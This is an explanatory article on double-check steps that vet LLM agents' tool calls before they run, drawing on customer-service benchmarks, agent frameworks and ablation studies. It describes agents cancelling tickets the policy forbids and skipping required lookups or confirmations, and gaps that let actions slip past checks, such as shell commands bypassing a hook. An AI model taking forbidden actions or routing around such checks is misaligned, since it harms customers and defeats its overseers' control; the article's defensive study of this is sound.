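# Double-check steps in LLM agent workflows: do they reduce forbidden or procedurally wrong tool use?

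## What is a double-check step, and which errors is it meant to catch?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order, cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. A double-check step examines a proposed tool call before the tool runs. A program or another LLM call compares the proposal with the rules and the facts of the case, then lets it through or sends it back. Researchers call this checker a verifier, a guard or a gate.

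Most of the evidence on checkers comes from simulated customer service. In a simple example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a basic economy ticket bought last week because their plans have changed. The customer has no travel insurance, and the flight is going ahead. The airline's policy, the written rules the agent must follow, forbids cancelling this ticket, but the agent has a tool that would cancel it anyway.

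### The agent loop

The agent works in a loop. At each turn, the model reads its instructions, which include the policy, and the conversation so far. It then either writes to the customer or proposes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. The software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The agent can access the airline's records only through tool calls. Read-only calls retrieve information, such as when the customer bought the ticket, while state-changing calls, which many papers call "mutating" or "write" calls, alter records such as the booking.

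A double-check step tests an agent's proposed tool call before the function runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) does this with short programs that read the relevant record and test the call against a rule. If the call fails, the function doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result. The agent can then propose something else or explain to the customer why the ticket can't be cancelled. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) also checks calls before they run, but it uses a language model that reads the whole conversation, and it checks only state-changing calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also covers checks during and after execution. A check that runs after a ticket has been cancelled can only report the error, not prevent it.

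The checker's position comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson was worried about a malicious user, whereas the agent in the airline example is only mistaken.

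The double-check step also comes from work on self-critique in language models. In Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, a model criticises its own attempt in words and tries again. This suits puzzles better than customer service, where the first attempt may already have cancelled the wrong ticket. A double-check step moves the criticism before the action.

### Forbidden actions and skipped steps

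The cancellation rules in the example are those that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published with a set of test tasks. If the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, the agent may cancel when at least one of four conditions holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

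The customer in the example meets none of them, so cancelling the ticket is forbidden, however carefully the agent does it.

If the customer instead bought the ticket this morning, the policy allows the cancellation but also sets out the steps the agent must follow. The agent must obtain the customer's ID, the booking number and the reason, list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It must also confirm that one of the four conditions holds, in this case by checking the purchase date in the booking record. An agent that cancels without opening the record, or without getting the yes, has made a procedural error even though the database ends up exactly as it should.

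*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case as its example. A customer gives a booking number and mentions having booked that morning, and in several runs the agent cancelled the booking without checking the date. The paper calls this a near miss. To detect near misses, the researchers take the program that would check each state-changing call and identify the read-only lookups it needs. They then search the earlier conversation for each lookup or another that yields the same information. If neither is there, the agent acted without knowing whether the policy allowed the action. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-chat and Gemini 3 Pro, on airline tasks. Of the runs that involved state-changing calls, 8–17% contained a near miss even though the outcome was right.

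Counting individual calls instead of whole runs tends to give higher figures. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent with no checker made 25.4% of its state-changing calls without a required lookup in successful airline runs, and 47.6% in retail. Using a similar count on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues found 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.8% for GPT 5.4. These figures include only missing lookups, not missing confirmations, so the full rate of skipped steps is probably higher.

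Skipping a required check matters even when the result is right, because the customer may be mistaken or lying. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to Gold members. When a patient claimed Gold membership in passing, virtually every agent calculated the payment without looking the patient up. The charge is correct if the patient really is a Gold member, but otherwise the agent has applied a discount it was forbidden to give.

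A checker also needs more information to catch skipped steps. A program can often tell from the booking record whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation, but the record does not show whether the customer agreed to cancel. Kang and colleagues examined 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that whether 29 of them are met depends on the conversation or on earlier tool results. The cancellation call is identical whether or not the customer agreed, so a checker that sees only the call cannot tell the two cases apart.

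Some errors never reach a checker. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) sorted 36 failed retail runs of a GPT-4o agent by cause. In 55% the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information, in 25% it made the wrong decision under the rules, and in 19% it did only part of what the customer wanted. GPT-4o is an old model, and the shares will have changed since. A checker can stop a wrong decision but not an omission, because an omission produces no call to examine. A checker that looks only at tool calls also misses false statements to the customer.

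### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

If nobody checks the forbidden cancellation, a permissive tool will carry it out, because it runs any well-formed call. An airline's cancellation tool, as Reddy and colleagues describe it, may confirm that the booking exists and then set its status to cancelled, whatever the fare. The policy in *τ²-Bench* explicitly warns the agent that the tool does not test the cancellation rules. The call returns normally, and the agent tells the customer that the ticket is cancelled, with no error message to show that the record is wrong.

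A self-enforcing tool checks a rule in its own code. For example, the retail exchange tool in *τ-bench* looks up the order and returns an error, changing nothing, unless the order's status is "delivered". The agent sees the error and can correct its mistake. A separate checker for the same rule would mostly repeat the tool's work.

A single tool can enforce some rules and not others. The airline booking tool returns an error for a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the policy ties that number to cabin and membership level. The retail exchange tool checks order status, stock and gift-card balance, but it cannot enforce the rule that the customer must confirm the exchange, because none of its arguments records the confirmation. A checker is therefore useful for the rules that a tool does not enforce.

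With a gpt-4o-mini agent on the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failed runs ended with a wrong database and no tool error. Not all of these failures are forbidden actions, since a forgotten change or a change to the wrong flight can also leave the database wrong without causing an error. Rabinovich and colleagues, using other agents, reported that policy violations made up roughly a quarter of all failed airline runs. The two figures should not be subtracted from each other because they come from different models, but the smaller one is the better guide to how many failures a policy check could fix.

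### The four verdicts

A checker can allow or block a call, and the call can comply with the policy or violate it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Call complies with the policy | Call violates the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker lets it through** | Correct pass: the agent cancels this morning's ticket after reading the booking and getting a yes | Miss: the agent cancels last week's non-cancellable ticket |
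| **Checker blocks it** | False block: the customer is entitled to the cancellation and the checker stops it | Correct block: last week's ticket stays booked |

A checker that blocked everything would never miss a violation, but it would be useless because it would also block every permitted change. Researchers therefore look separately at refusal tasks, where the agent should decline the request, and action tasks, where it should carry out a permitted change. Kang and colleagues count 24 refusal tasks and 26 action tasks in the airline test set, so a checker that blocked everything would appear to do very well on the refusal tasks but fail all the action tasks.

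Verdicts are harder to assign to cells than the table suggests. Kang and colleagues label calls by the type of task, so a block counts as correct on a refusal task and false on an action task. They acknowledge that this does not establish whether a particular call broke the policy. An agent on an action task may well propose the cancellation before the customer has confirmed it, and a checker that blocks the call is then right. Reddy and colleagues compare each blocked call with the benchmark's own solution and count the block as false if the solution contains that call. This means a block for a missing lookup also counts as false whenever the change was the right one. Some published "false blocks" may therefore be justified demands for a missing step.

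### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the research on checkers uses two benchmarks from the company Sierra, τ-bench (2024) and its successor τ²-bench (2025). In both, a language model plays the customer. It receives a written brief that the agent can't see, with an identity, a request and some preferences, and talks with the agent until it chooses to end the conversation. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The retail domain has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders.

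Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, when a phone has no signal, the agent must talk the customer through switching off airplane mode or reseating the SIM card. The domain's 114 standard tasks are a sample from 2,285 that they generated by combining small faults.

A program scores each run by its outcome. In the airline and retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, it compares the final database with the single correct state the designers worked out in advance, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The run succeeds only if both are right. In telecom tasks, the program tests conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service again. For the non-cancellable ticket, the correct final database still contains the ticket.

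This method is fast, needs no human judge and lets the agent reach the outcome by any route, but it can miss policy violations along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still score a success. An agent could also score a success after cancelling an eligible ticket without reading it first. A checker that prevents skipped steps may therefore not raise the score, and it can lower the score if a justified block keeps the agent from reaching the right outcome.

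The simulated customer also adds noise. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The annotators found customer mistakes serious enough to make success impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The benchmark's answer keys have also contained errors.

### Pass^k

An airline needs an agent that declines the forbidden cancellation every time, which an average success rate does not measure. Yao and colleagues introduced Pass^k for this purpose: the estimated chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

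Pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain nothing but successes.

Suppose the agent handles the cancellation request correctly in three trials out of four. Pass^1 is 3/4, or 0.75. Four trials make six possible pairs, three of which contain only successes, so Pass^2 is 0.5. One of the four possible groups of three contains only successes, so Pass^3 is 0.25. The only group of four includes the failure, so Pass^4 is 0. With four trials per task, each task therefore scores 1 on Pass^4 if every trial succeeds and 0 otherwise. The measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is instead the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same agent scores 1 on pass@k from k = 2 onwards.

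An agent's average success rate can be much higher than the rate at which it succeeds every time. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts (Pass^8). Newer models do better, but a gap remains. When Kang and colleagues tested an agent with no checker on airline tasks, it succeeded in all four trials on 46% of tasks with GPT 5.4 and on 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

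## How is a checking step built into an agent?

To add a checker to the airline agent, a builder chooses which calls it examines, what information it receives, who or what judges the call, which verdicts are possible, and what message the agent gets after a block. The builder also decides what happens when the checker crashes, when the agent keeps proposing a forbidden call, and when a case needs human review.

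### Which calls trigger the check

The simplest way to decide when to run a check is to list the tools that trigger it. Kang and colleagues run their checker on six airline tools, but not on lookups. The six tools book or cancel a reservation, change its flights, passengers or bags, or send a compensation certificate.

Agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, work in much the same way. In the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for agents that run on Claude, a developer registers a "hook", a function that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. A "matcher" selects the tools it applies to by name. Anthropic gives the example of a hook meant to keep the agent from changing `.env` files, which often hold passwords. It runs for the Write and Edit tools and rejects any path that ends in `/.env`. However, the hook doesn't run if the agent changes the file with a shell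 command. On Windows, where paths contain backslashes, it misses the file even when the agent uses Write.

Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor is therefore harder to meet than it looks. A list of tool names works for the airline agent because only one of its tools cancels bookings. An agent with a shell can carry out the same action in many ways, so a list of names can miss some of them.

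A trigger can also depend on the tool call's arguments. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, lets developers attach a test to a tool so that only some of its calls pause for review. A shop could use this to review large refunds and let small ones through.

### What the checker can see

A checker can enforce some rules by reading only the tool call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built one that extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a table-deletion command hidden in a database query. It stopped all 48 attacks in their test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of them queries with "or" conditions. It would not stop an agent from cancelling the non-cancellable ticket, because the cancellation call contains only a booking number.

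How many rules a checker can apply from a tool call's arguments alone depends on the design of the tools. *PolicyGuide* sorts the rules of τ²-Bench by what a checker must know to apply them. The arguments are enough for about a third of the airline requirements, since the booking tool takes the whole reservation as its arguments. None of the 28 retail requirements can be checked this way, because retail calls mostly refer to records by ID. Of those 28, 13 depend on the conversation, 14 on an earlier lookup and one on both.

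A builder can therefore also give the checker the database record, the conversation, earlier tool results and the policy text. The retail rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that expresses policies in the proof language Lean, use several of these. The agent may change an order only if the customer has proved their identity, owns the order and has confirmed the change, and the agent has read the order's status.

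A checker given a long context can miss the fact that matters. For this reason, *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) kept the context of its checking agents very short. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. For the airline, though, the customer's "yes" may be anywhere in the conversation, so a checker that receives too little of it will block a cancellation the customer has confirmed.

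### Who or what judges

The judge can be a program, a language model or a person. Anthropic lists five kinds of hook for its coding agent, Claude Code: a script, a web service, a tool on an external server, a single prompt to a Claude model, and a second agent that can read files before it decides. The last is still experimental.

Which judge is suitable depends mostly on the rule. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Programs test 16 of them, including limits on passenger numbers and connection times. During training, a hybrid judge that includes a language model tests the other four, including explicit confirmation. Confirmation is awkward for a program to test because customers agree in many different words, and a reply such as "yes, but keep the return flight" is not agreement to cancel the whole booking.

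Checkers written as code take less time and computation to run than checkers that use a language model. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for their pattern checker, which is negligible beside a language model's response time. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which compares both kinds of checker, counts one additional model call per state-changing tool call for the checker of Kang and colleagues and none for a code checker. But a person or a model must first turn the policy into code.

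A builder who picks a language model for the check must also decide how separate it should be from the agent. Kang and colleagues use a separate call to a model from the same family as the agent's. For comparison, they tested a version in which the agent itself reviews the pending tool call, using the same policy and checklist.

### Verdicts and feedback

A verdict can be as simple as pass or block. *TACT-Bench* describes a checker by Kang and colleagues that first marks every item on a checklist as met, not met or not applicable, then gives the agent an overall verdict and a message of one to three sentences. The builder can use the marks to see which rule led to a block.

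Frameworks offer more verdicts. A Claude hook can allow a call, deny it, ask a person, or defer it, which ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. The hook can also change the call's arguments before it runs. If several hooks return different verdicts, the strictest applies, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. An empty result gives no verdict, so the call still has to pass the normal permission rules.

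In LangChain's version, a human reviewer can approve a tool call, edit it, reject it, or respond in the tool's place. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the agent receives that message as a successful tool result. An airline agent could then tell a customer that a ticket is cancelled when it isn't. If the reviewer changes a call's arguments a lot, the agent may also reconsider its approach and run the tool several times.

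The agent also needs a message explaining what went wrong. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, describes two ways to stop a call. The checker can skip the call and return a message to the model, or raise an error that halts the whole run. Halting the run suits an attack, but it is far too drastic for a missing confirmation, because the agent only needs to ask the customer to confirm and then try again.

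### When the checker crashes or the agent keeps trying

When a checker crashes or takes too long, it either fails open, meaning the tool call still runs, or fails closed, meaning the call does not run. This is easy to get wrong with Anthropic's defaults. In the Agent SDK, a hook function fails open if it crashes but fails closed if it exceeds its time limit before a tool call. In Claude Code, a script normally fails open in both cases. A script can block a call by exiting with code 2, but code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, lets the call run. A mistyped file path also lets the call run, because the script never starts. To make these failures block the call, the developer must set the `onFailure` option to "block".

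When a checker stops working, it can either fail open, which lets every violation through, or fail closed, which blocks every change, including permitted ones. OpenAI advises failing closed in cybersecurity work if a review times out or is unavailable. An airline could reasonably do the same for cancellations, which are hard to reverse, and still let agents look up flights.

The builder also needs to limit retries, because an agent that keeps proposing the same rejected call could otherwise loop indefinitely. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software can end the attempt, hand the case to a person, or run the last proposal anyway. Running the proposal prevents a mistaken checker from permanently blocking a permitted call, but it also lets a forbidden call through if the agent repeats it often enough.

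Separately from any checking step, many frameworks automatically retry a tool call that has failed for technical reasons. When each call has its own human review, LangChain tells developers to place that review outside the retry mechanism, because otherwise the reviewer has to answer again at every retry.

Finally, the builder decides when to ask a person. In OpenAI's example, a `cancel_order` tool is marked as needing approval. When the agent proposes the call, the software pauses the run and saves its state. The application resumes the run after someone approves or rejects the call. Yuan and colleagues send only high-risk calls to a reviewer and suspend the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a decision.

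LangGraph will wait indefinitely for a reviewer's approval, and the facts can change while it waits. For example, a ticket may qualify for cancellation because the customer has just bought it, but no longer qualify when a reviewer approves the request two days later. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before taking the action.

When an agent resumes after a conditional review, LangChain checks again whether the call needs review. If it no longer does, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's decision. Suppose a company requires review only outside office hours. If the agent proposes a refund at night and a reviewer rejects it at nine the next morning, the refund still goes through because office hours have begun.

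### The whole step in pseudocode

These choices fit into a short function that stands between the agent and its tools:

```
function handle(tool, args):
    if tool not in CHECKED_TOOLS:
        return run(tool, args)

    try:
        verdict, reason = judge(tool, args, booking_record,
                                conversation, policy)
    if the judge crashes or times out:
        verdict, reason = ON_FAILURE, "The check did not finish."

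    if verdict is "ask":
        verdict, reason = wait_for_person(tool, args)
    if verdict is "allow":
        return run(tool, args)

    blocks = blocks + 1
    if blocks == MAX_BLOCKS:
        return AT_LIMIT(tool, args)
    return "Not run. " + reason
```

The names in capitals are the builder's settings. In this example, `CHECKED_TOOLS` contains the state-changing tools, `ON_FAILURE` is "block", `MAX_BLOCKS` is 3, and `AT_LIMIT` is set to hand the conversation to a human colleague. The block count starts at zero in each conversation.

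Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket bought last week. The agent reads the booking, gets the customer's confirmation and proposes `cancel_reservation`. This tool is on the list of tools to check, so the judge compares the record with the four conditions. It finds that none holds and returns "block" with the reason: "This booking meets none of the conditions for cancellation. Explain this to the customer." The cancellation tool never runs, the count rises to one, and the agent receives the judge's message instead of a tool result.

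If the agent now explains the rule and stops, the outcome is right. If the customer pleads and the agent proposes the call twice more, the case goes to a colleague after the third block. If the builder had set `AT_LIMIT` to run the last proposal, the third attempt would have cancelled the ticket.

**A missing confirmation.** Another customer bought a ticket this morning and wants to cancel it. The agent has the customer's ID, the booking number and the reason for cancelling, and it has read the booking record. It proposes the cancellation without listing the details or asking the customer to confirm. The judge finds that the ticket qualifies but the customer hasn't confirmed, so it blocks the call with a different message: "List the details of the cancellation and get an explicit yes, then call the tool again."

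After the agent asks and the customer agrees, the agent proposes exactly the same call as before. This time the judge finds the customer's confirmation, and the tool runs. Because the arguments are identical both times, the software must not reuse its earlier verdict or assume that every repeated call means the agent is ignoring a rejection. It should also prevent one confirmation from authorising two changes. For calls that need approval, *LEANGUARD* requires a confirmation that no earlier call has used.

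### Input filters, later reviews and rollback

An input filter checks the customer's message. OpenAI's example rejects or flags requests for help with maths homework. This works for requests that an agent should never handle, but not for "please cancel my booking", because the message is the same whether the ticket was bought this morning, when cancelling is allowed, or last week, when it isn't. In OpenAI's SDK, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain. By default they also run alongside the model, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the filter stops it.

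An airline can review a finished run to find which customers to compensate and which rules its agents keep breaking, but that is too late to save the ticket. Claude hooks can also run right after a tool call and replace the result that the model receives.

A more ambitious approach is to undo the action. Chang and Geng combine validation with rollback, using the "saga", a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long piece of work into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each step with a compensating step, C₁, …, Cₙ, that reverses it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁, reversing the most recent completed step first.

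In their travel example, the system books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, it cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight. Validation agents check things such as prices, dates and whether the trip stays within its $5,000 budget. A serious failure triggers these compensating steps. If the failure is minor, such as a missing detail, the system tries to repair it without starting again.

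Rollback can deal with errors that checking a single call could not have prevented. The hotel booking was correct when the agent made it and became a mistake only when the train fell through. But a compensating step rarely restores the original situation. In Chang and Geng's example, the compensating step cancels flights "with applicable fees", and after an airline wrongly cancels a ticket, someone else may buy the seat. For actions that are hard to reverse, checking beforehand is much better protection.

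The experimental support for *SagaLLM* is thin. Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1, all from 2025 or earlier, on planning problems. In one, a family prepares Thanksgiving dinner and a relative's flight is three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, although the instructions required someone to stay. This shows why a separate check of the constraints might help, but the paper compares individual schedules, not repeated trials, and none of the experiments involved booking or reversing anything. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems to explain why models can't reliably check themselves, which is a stretch, since those theorems concern what formal systems can prove.

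### Testing a workflow for paths around the check

Some agents follow an explicit workflow graph, in which nodes are steps and arrows show which step may come next. A builder can check such a graph for missing approvals before deploying the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph from the code of four frameworks, including LangGraph, then deletes every human approval node and searches outwards from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path leads to that tool without approval, and the program prints the path.

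Suppose an airline routes cancellations through a manager, and a developer later adds a shortcut for urgent cases that skips the manager. The search still finds a path from the start through the urgent branch to the cancellation tool after the manager's node is deleted. Ordinary testing would reveal the gap only if someone tested an urgent case. A weaker test that checks only whether the graph contains a human node would miss the gap.

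Xavier and colleagues used the weaker test when they counted defects, and found that ten of their 18 workflows had no human node. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known faults, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is in real companies. They also accept that several of the ten may not need human approval.

The stronger test has its own blind spots:

- In LangGraph, *Agentproof* recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would therefore overlook a node named `manager_review` and raise a false alarm, while a node named `human_readable_summary` could pass for an approval.
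- The search follows every arrow, including routes that the agent could never take in practice, which can also cause false alarms.
- Some frameworks let the graph change while the agent runs, and then the earlier result no longer holds.
- The test shows that each path passes through a person, not that the person said yes. If a developer accidentally connects the "reject" branch to the cancellation tool, the graph still passes.

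*Agentproof* also has a small language for rules about order, but these rules cannot refer to earlier events. Its rule for software releases requires an approval after a deployment, so an approval that comes too late would satisfy it. To check that approval comes first, the builder needs the deletion test. But that test is of little use for a plain agent loop like the airline example, because the model can choose any tool at any turn and the graph has hardly any structure to examine.

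### Support in current frameworks

By late 2026, all three frameworks discussed here let developers stop a tool call before it runs, but they differ in what they check automatically and what they leave to a person.

| | Claude hooks | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain and LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What selects the call** | Tool name; Claude Code can also test the arguments | The developer attaches a check to a particular tool | Tool name, with an optional test of the call |
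| **Possible verdicts** | Allow, deny, ask or defer | Allow, reject with a message, or halt the run | A person approves, edits, rejects or responds |
| **Human review** | "Ask" requests a decision; "defer" lets the application resume later | The run pauses and saves its state | The run pauses and waits indefinitely |
| **A gap to watch for** | A shell command can do what a checked tool does | Checks on function tools do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in shell tool | A review condition that changes during the pause can override a rejection |

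These frameworks provide a place for a check but don't contain the airline's policy. The builder still has to write the judge, supply the database record and choose what happens when a check fails. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because checks on an agent's input or final answer don't cover every tool call in between.

Companies have published little about their own use of such checks. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a pattern called "Tool Sequence Guardrails". Its example has four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and execute the transfer. Before each call, a control layer checks that the required earlier steps are complete, that the action belongs at this point in the workflow, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit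 on retries. If the agent tries to transfer money before approval, the layer rejects the call and names the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or pass the case on. Teams can often set these rules in a configuration file without changing the program.

This is similar to the missing confirmation in the airline example, and it suggests that companies as well as researchers worry about skipped steps. But American Express does not say which of its products use the pattern, or report how many errors the checks caught or how many correct actions they blocked.

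## How can an experiment show that the check made the difference?

If an airline adds a checker and its agent then handles more requests correctly, something other than the blocked calls may have caused the improvement. A checker that uses a language model also adds computation, presents the rules to a model a second time, and gives the agent feedback on what to do next. Any of these might help even if the checker never stopped a call. Comparing the agent with and without the checker measures only their combined effect. Knowing which part helped matters because an extra reminder in the agent's instructions is much cheaper than a second model call before every cancellation.

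### A control for each ingredient

Researchers separate the ingredients by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and holding the rest fixed.

| What the checker adds | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More computation | Make as many model calls, but leave the policy out of the checker's prompt |
| A second look at the rules | Have the agent review its own pending call, using the checker's policy and checklist |
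| Feedback | Block the same calls, but tell the agent only that the call did not run |
| Information about the case | Remove the checker's inputs one at a time |

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an agent on τ-bench, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The first was a plain agent, the second added a planner and a checker for general mistakes, and the third also gave the checker the policy rules. On airline tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the plain agent made 11.6 model calls per run, while the versions with checkers made 24.6 and 25.0. Comparing either of them with the plain agent can't separate the effect of the check from the effects of the planner and roughly twice as many model calls. The two versions with checkers differ only in the policy rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of those rules. They succeeded in 25.3%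 of runs without the rules and 23.3% with them, a difference well within the variation between repetitions.

Kang and colleagues tested self-review with a GPT 5.4 agent. Without review, the agent succeeded in all four trials on 23 of the 50 airline tasks. Self-review raised this to 25, and a separate checker raised it to 29. About a third of the checker's gain therefore came from having the agent look again, and the rest apparently came from using a separate checker. But the gap between 25 and 29 tasks is small, and it comes from one model and one wording of the self-review.

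Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their code checks with stronger prompting or a reflection step. They argue that prompting cannot help when a customer lies about the purchase date, because the agent knows the rule but has the wrong facts. But an instruction to read the booking record first might also correct the facts, so only an experiment can settle the question. Reminders helped in *SABER*, where Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) inserted a summary of the rules before state-changing calls and Qwen3-Thinking-235B solved 68% of corrected airline tasks, up from 58%.

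*LEANGUARD* separates the effect of blocking from the effect of feedback by comparing three versions of each agent. The first has no checker, the second is told only that a blocked call did not run, and the third is also told which rule it broke and given a hint. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters attempted 278 τ²-Bench tasks once in each version. They succeeded in 72.7% of runs without a checker, 68.9% with bare rejections and 70.9% with explanations. Agents later completed 5.5% of the rejected actions properly after a bare rejection and 9.1% after an explanation. Blocking alone lowered success, and explanations seem to have recovered about half of the loss. However, a difference as large as the 2 points between bare rejections and explanations would turn up about one time in eight even if explanations had no effect on success.

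Comparing explanations with bare rejections takes more than one run per task, because the model and the simulated customer choose some of their words at random, so the runs differ even before the first rejection. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with explanations than with bare rejections. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare rejections, the agent in the explanation version never received a rejection, so it never saw an explanation. A better design would save the run at the first rejection and continue it several times with each type of message.

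Recovery from the same tool error can also depend on where the error message appears and how much of the failed exchange stays in the conversation, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), which covers 13 open models. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. When the models always took their most likely next word, none of them wrote the failing call before it was in the transcript, but they reproduced it exactly on 19% of test items afterwards. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, not from the error message. Researchers who compare two rejection messages should therefore keep the blocked call in both versions or delete it from both.

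Kang and colleagues also hid the conversation from a version of their checker that had the policy but no checklist. On action tasks, success on a single attempt fell from 26% to zero in 104 runs. On refusal tasks, it rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%. The checker apparently blocked nearly everything because it had no record of the customer's "yes". Results from refusal tasks alone would have made hiding the conversation look like an improvement.

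Their test of the policy text is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once. They removed the text, leaving the checker only its checklist, and also made the verdict stricter, so that any unmet item forced a block. Single-attempt success on action tasks fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, but the loss may come from the stricter verdict. *TACT-Bench* has a better one-input ablation, which removes the checklist but keeps the same checker model, policy, conversation, tool results and settings, although the prompt has to change slightly to ask for a general verdict.

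### Tasks where the check fires

Researchers should confirm that a checker intervened before crediting it with a gain. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tested three checkers that could replace an agent's answers to school maths problems, but none replaced an answer in 60 tasks. Their verdicts therefore cannot explain any difference in scores between the checked and unchecked agents. Scores could differ simply because the model service did not guarantee the same answer to identical requests.

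For a checker that stays silent unless it rejects a call, researchers can split an overall gain Δ into two parts:

Δ = p × Δ_fire + (1 − p) × Δ_quiet

Here p is the share of tasks in which the checker rejects at least one call, Δ_fire is the gain on those tasks, and Δ_quiet is the gain on the others. If the checker is responsible for the improvement, Δ_quiet should be close to zero.

Reddy and colleagues tested four code checks with a gpt-4o-mini agent, running each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the checks and five times without. Success rose by 12.4 percentage points. The checks rejected at least one call in 26 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points, and it rose by 5.0 points in the other 24:

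0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

2.4 of the 12.4 points come from tasks in which the checks never stopped anything. Chance could plausibly explain this, since the 95% interval for the 5.0-point gain runs from −5.0 to 14.2.

The way Reddy and colleagues sorted the tasks may also have contributed. They looked for rejections only in the runs with checks, so a task went into the quiet group if the agent happened to behave well in all five of those runs. No such filter applied to the runs without checks. This makes the gain look too large in the quiet group and too small in the other group. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of runs would avoid the problem.

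The pattern was stronger with GPT-5.2. The success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a check fired and fell by 2.5 points on the other 32, for an overall gain of 10.4 points.

### Why success can barely move

A checker can stop almost every violation and still hardly raise the success rate. The following model is only an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. It uses five quantities:

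- *v* is the share of proposed calls that violate the policy.
- *r* is the share of those violations that the checker catches.
- *ρ* is the recovery rate, the share of caught violations after which the agent still completes the task correctly.
- *f* is the false-block rate, the share of compliant calls that the checker blocks.
- *ℓ* is the share of false blocks that ruin the task.

Assume that each task involves one state-changing proposal, that an executed violation always fails the task, and that nothing else goes wrong. Without a checker, the success rate is then 1 − *v*. With a checker, a task can succeed in two ways. Either the agent proposes a violation, the checker catches it and the agent recovers, which has probability *vrρ*, or the agent proposes a compliant call and no false block ruins the task, which has probability (1 − *v*)(1 − *fℓ*). Adding these and subtracting 1 − *v* gives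 the change in success:

*vrρ* − (1 − *v*)*fℓ*

If *v* = 0.2, *r* = 0.9, *ρ* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1 and *ℓ* = 0.5, the agent executes 20 violations per 100 tasks without the checker and 2 with it. But the agent recovers from only 5.4 of the 18 caught violations, and false blocks ruin 4 tasks that would have succeeded. So executed violations fall by 90%, while success rises only from 80% to 81.4%. If the recovery rate were below about 22%, success would fall.

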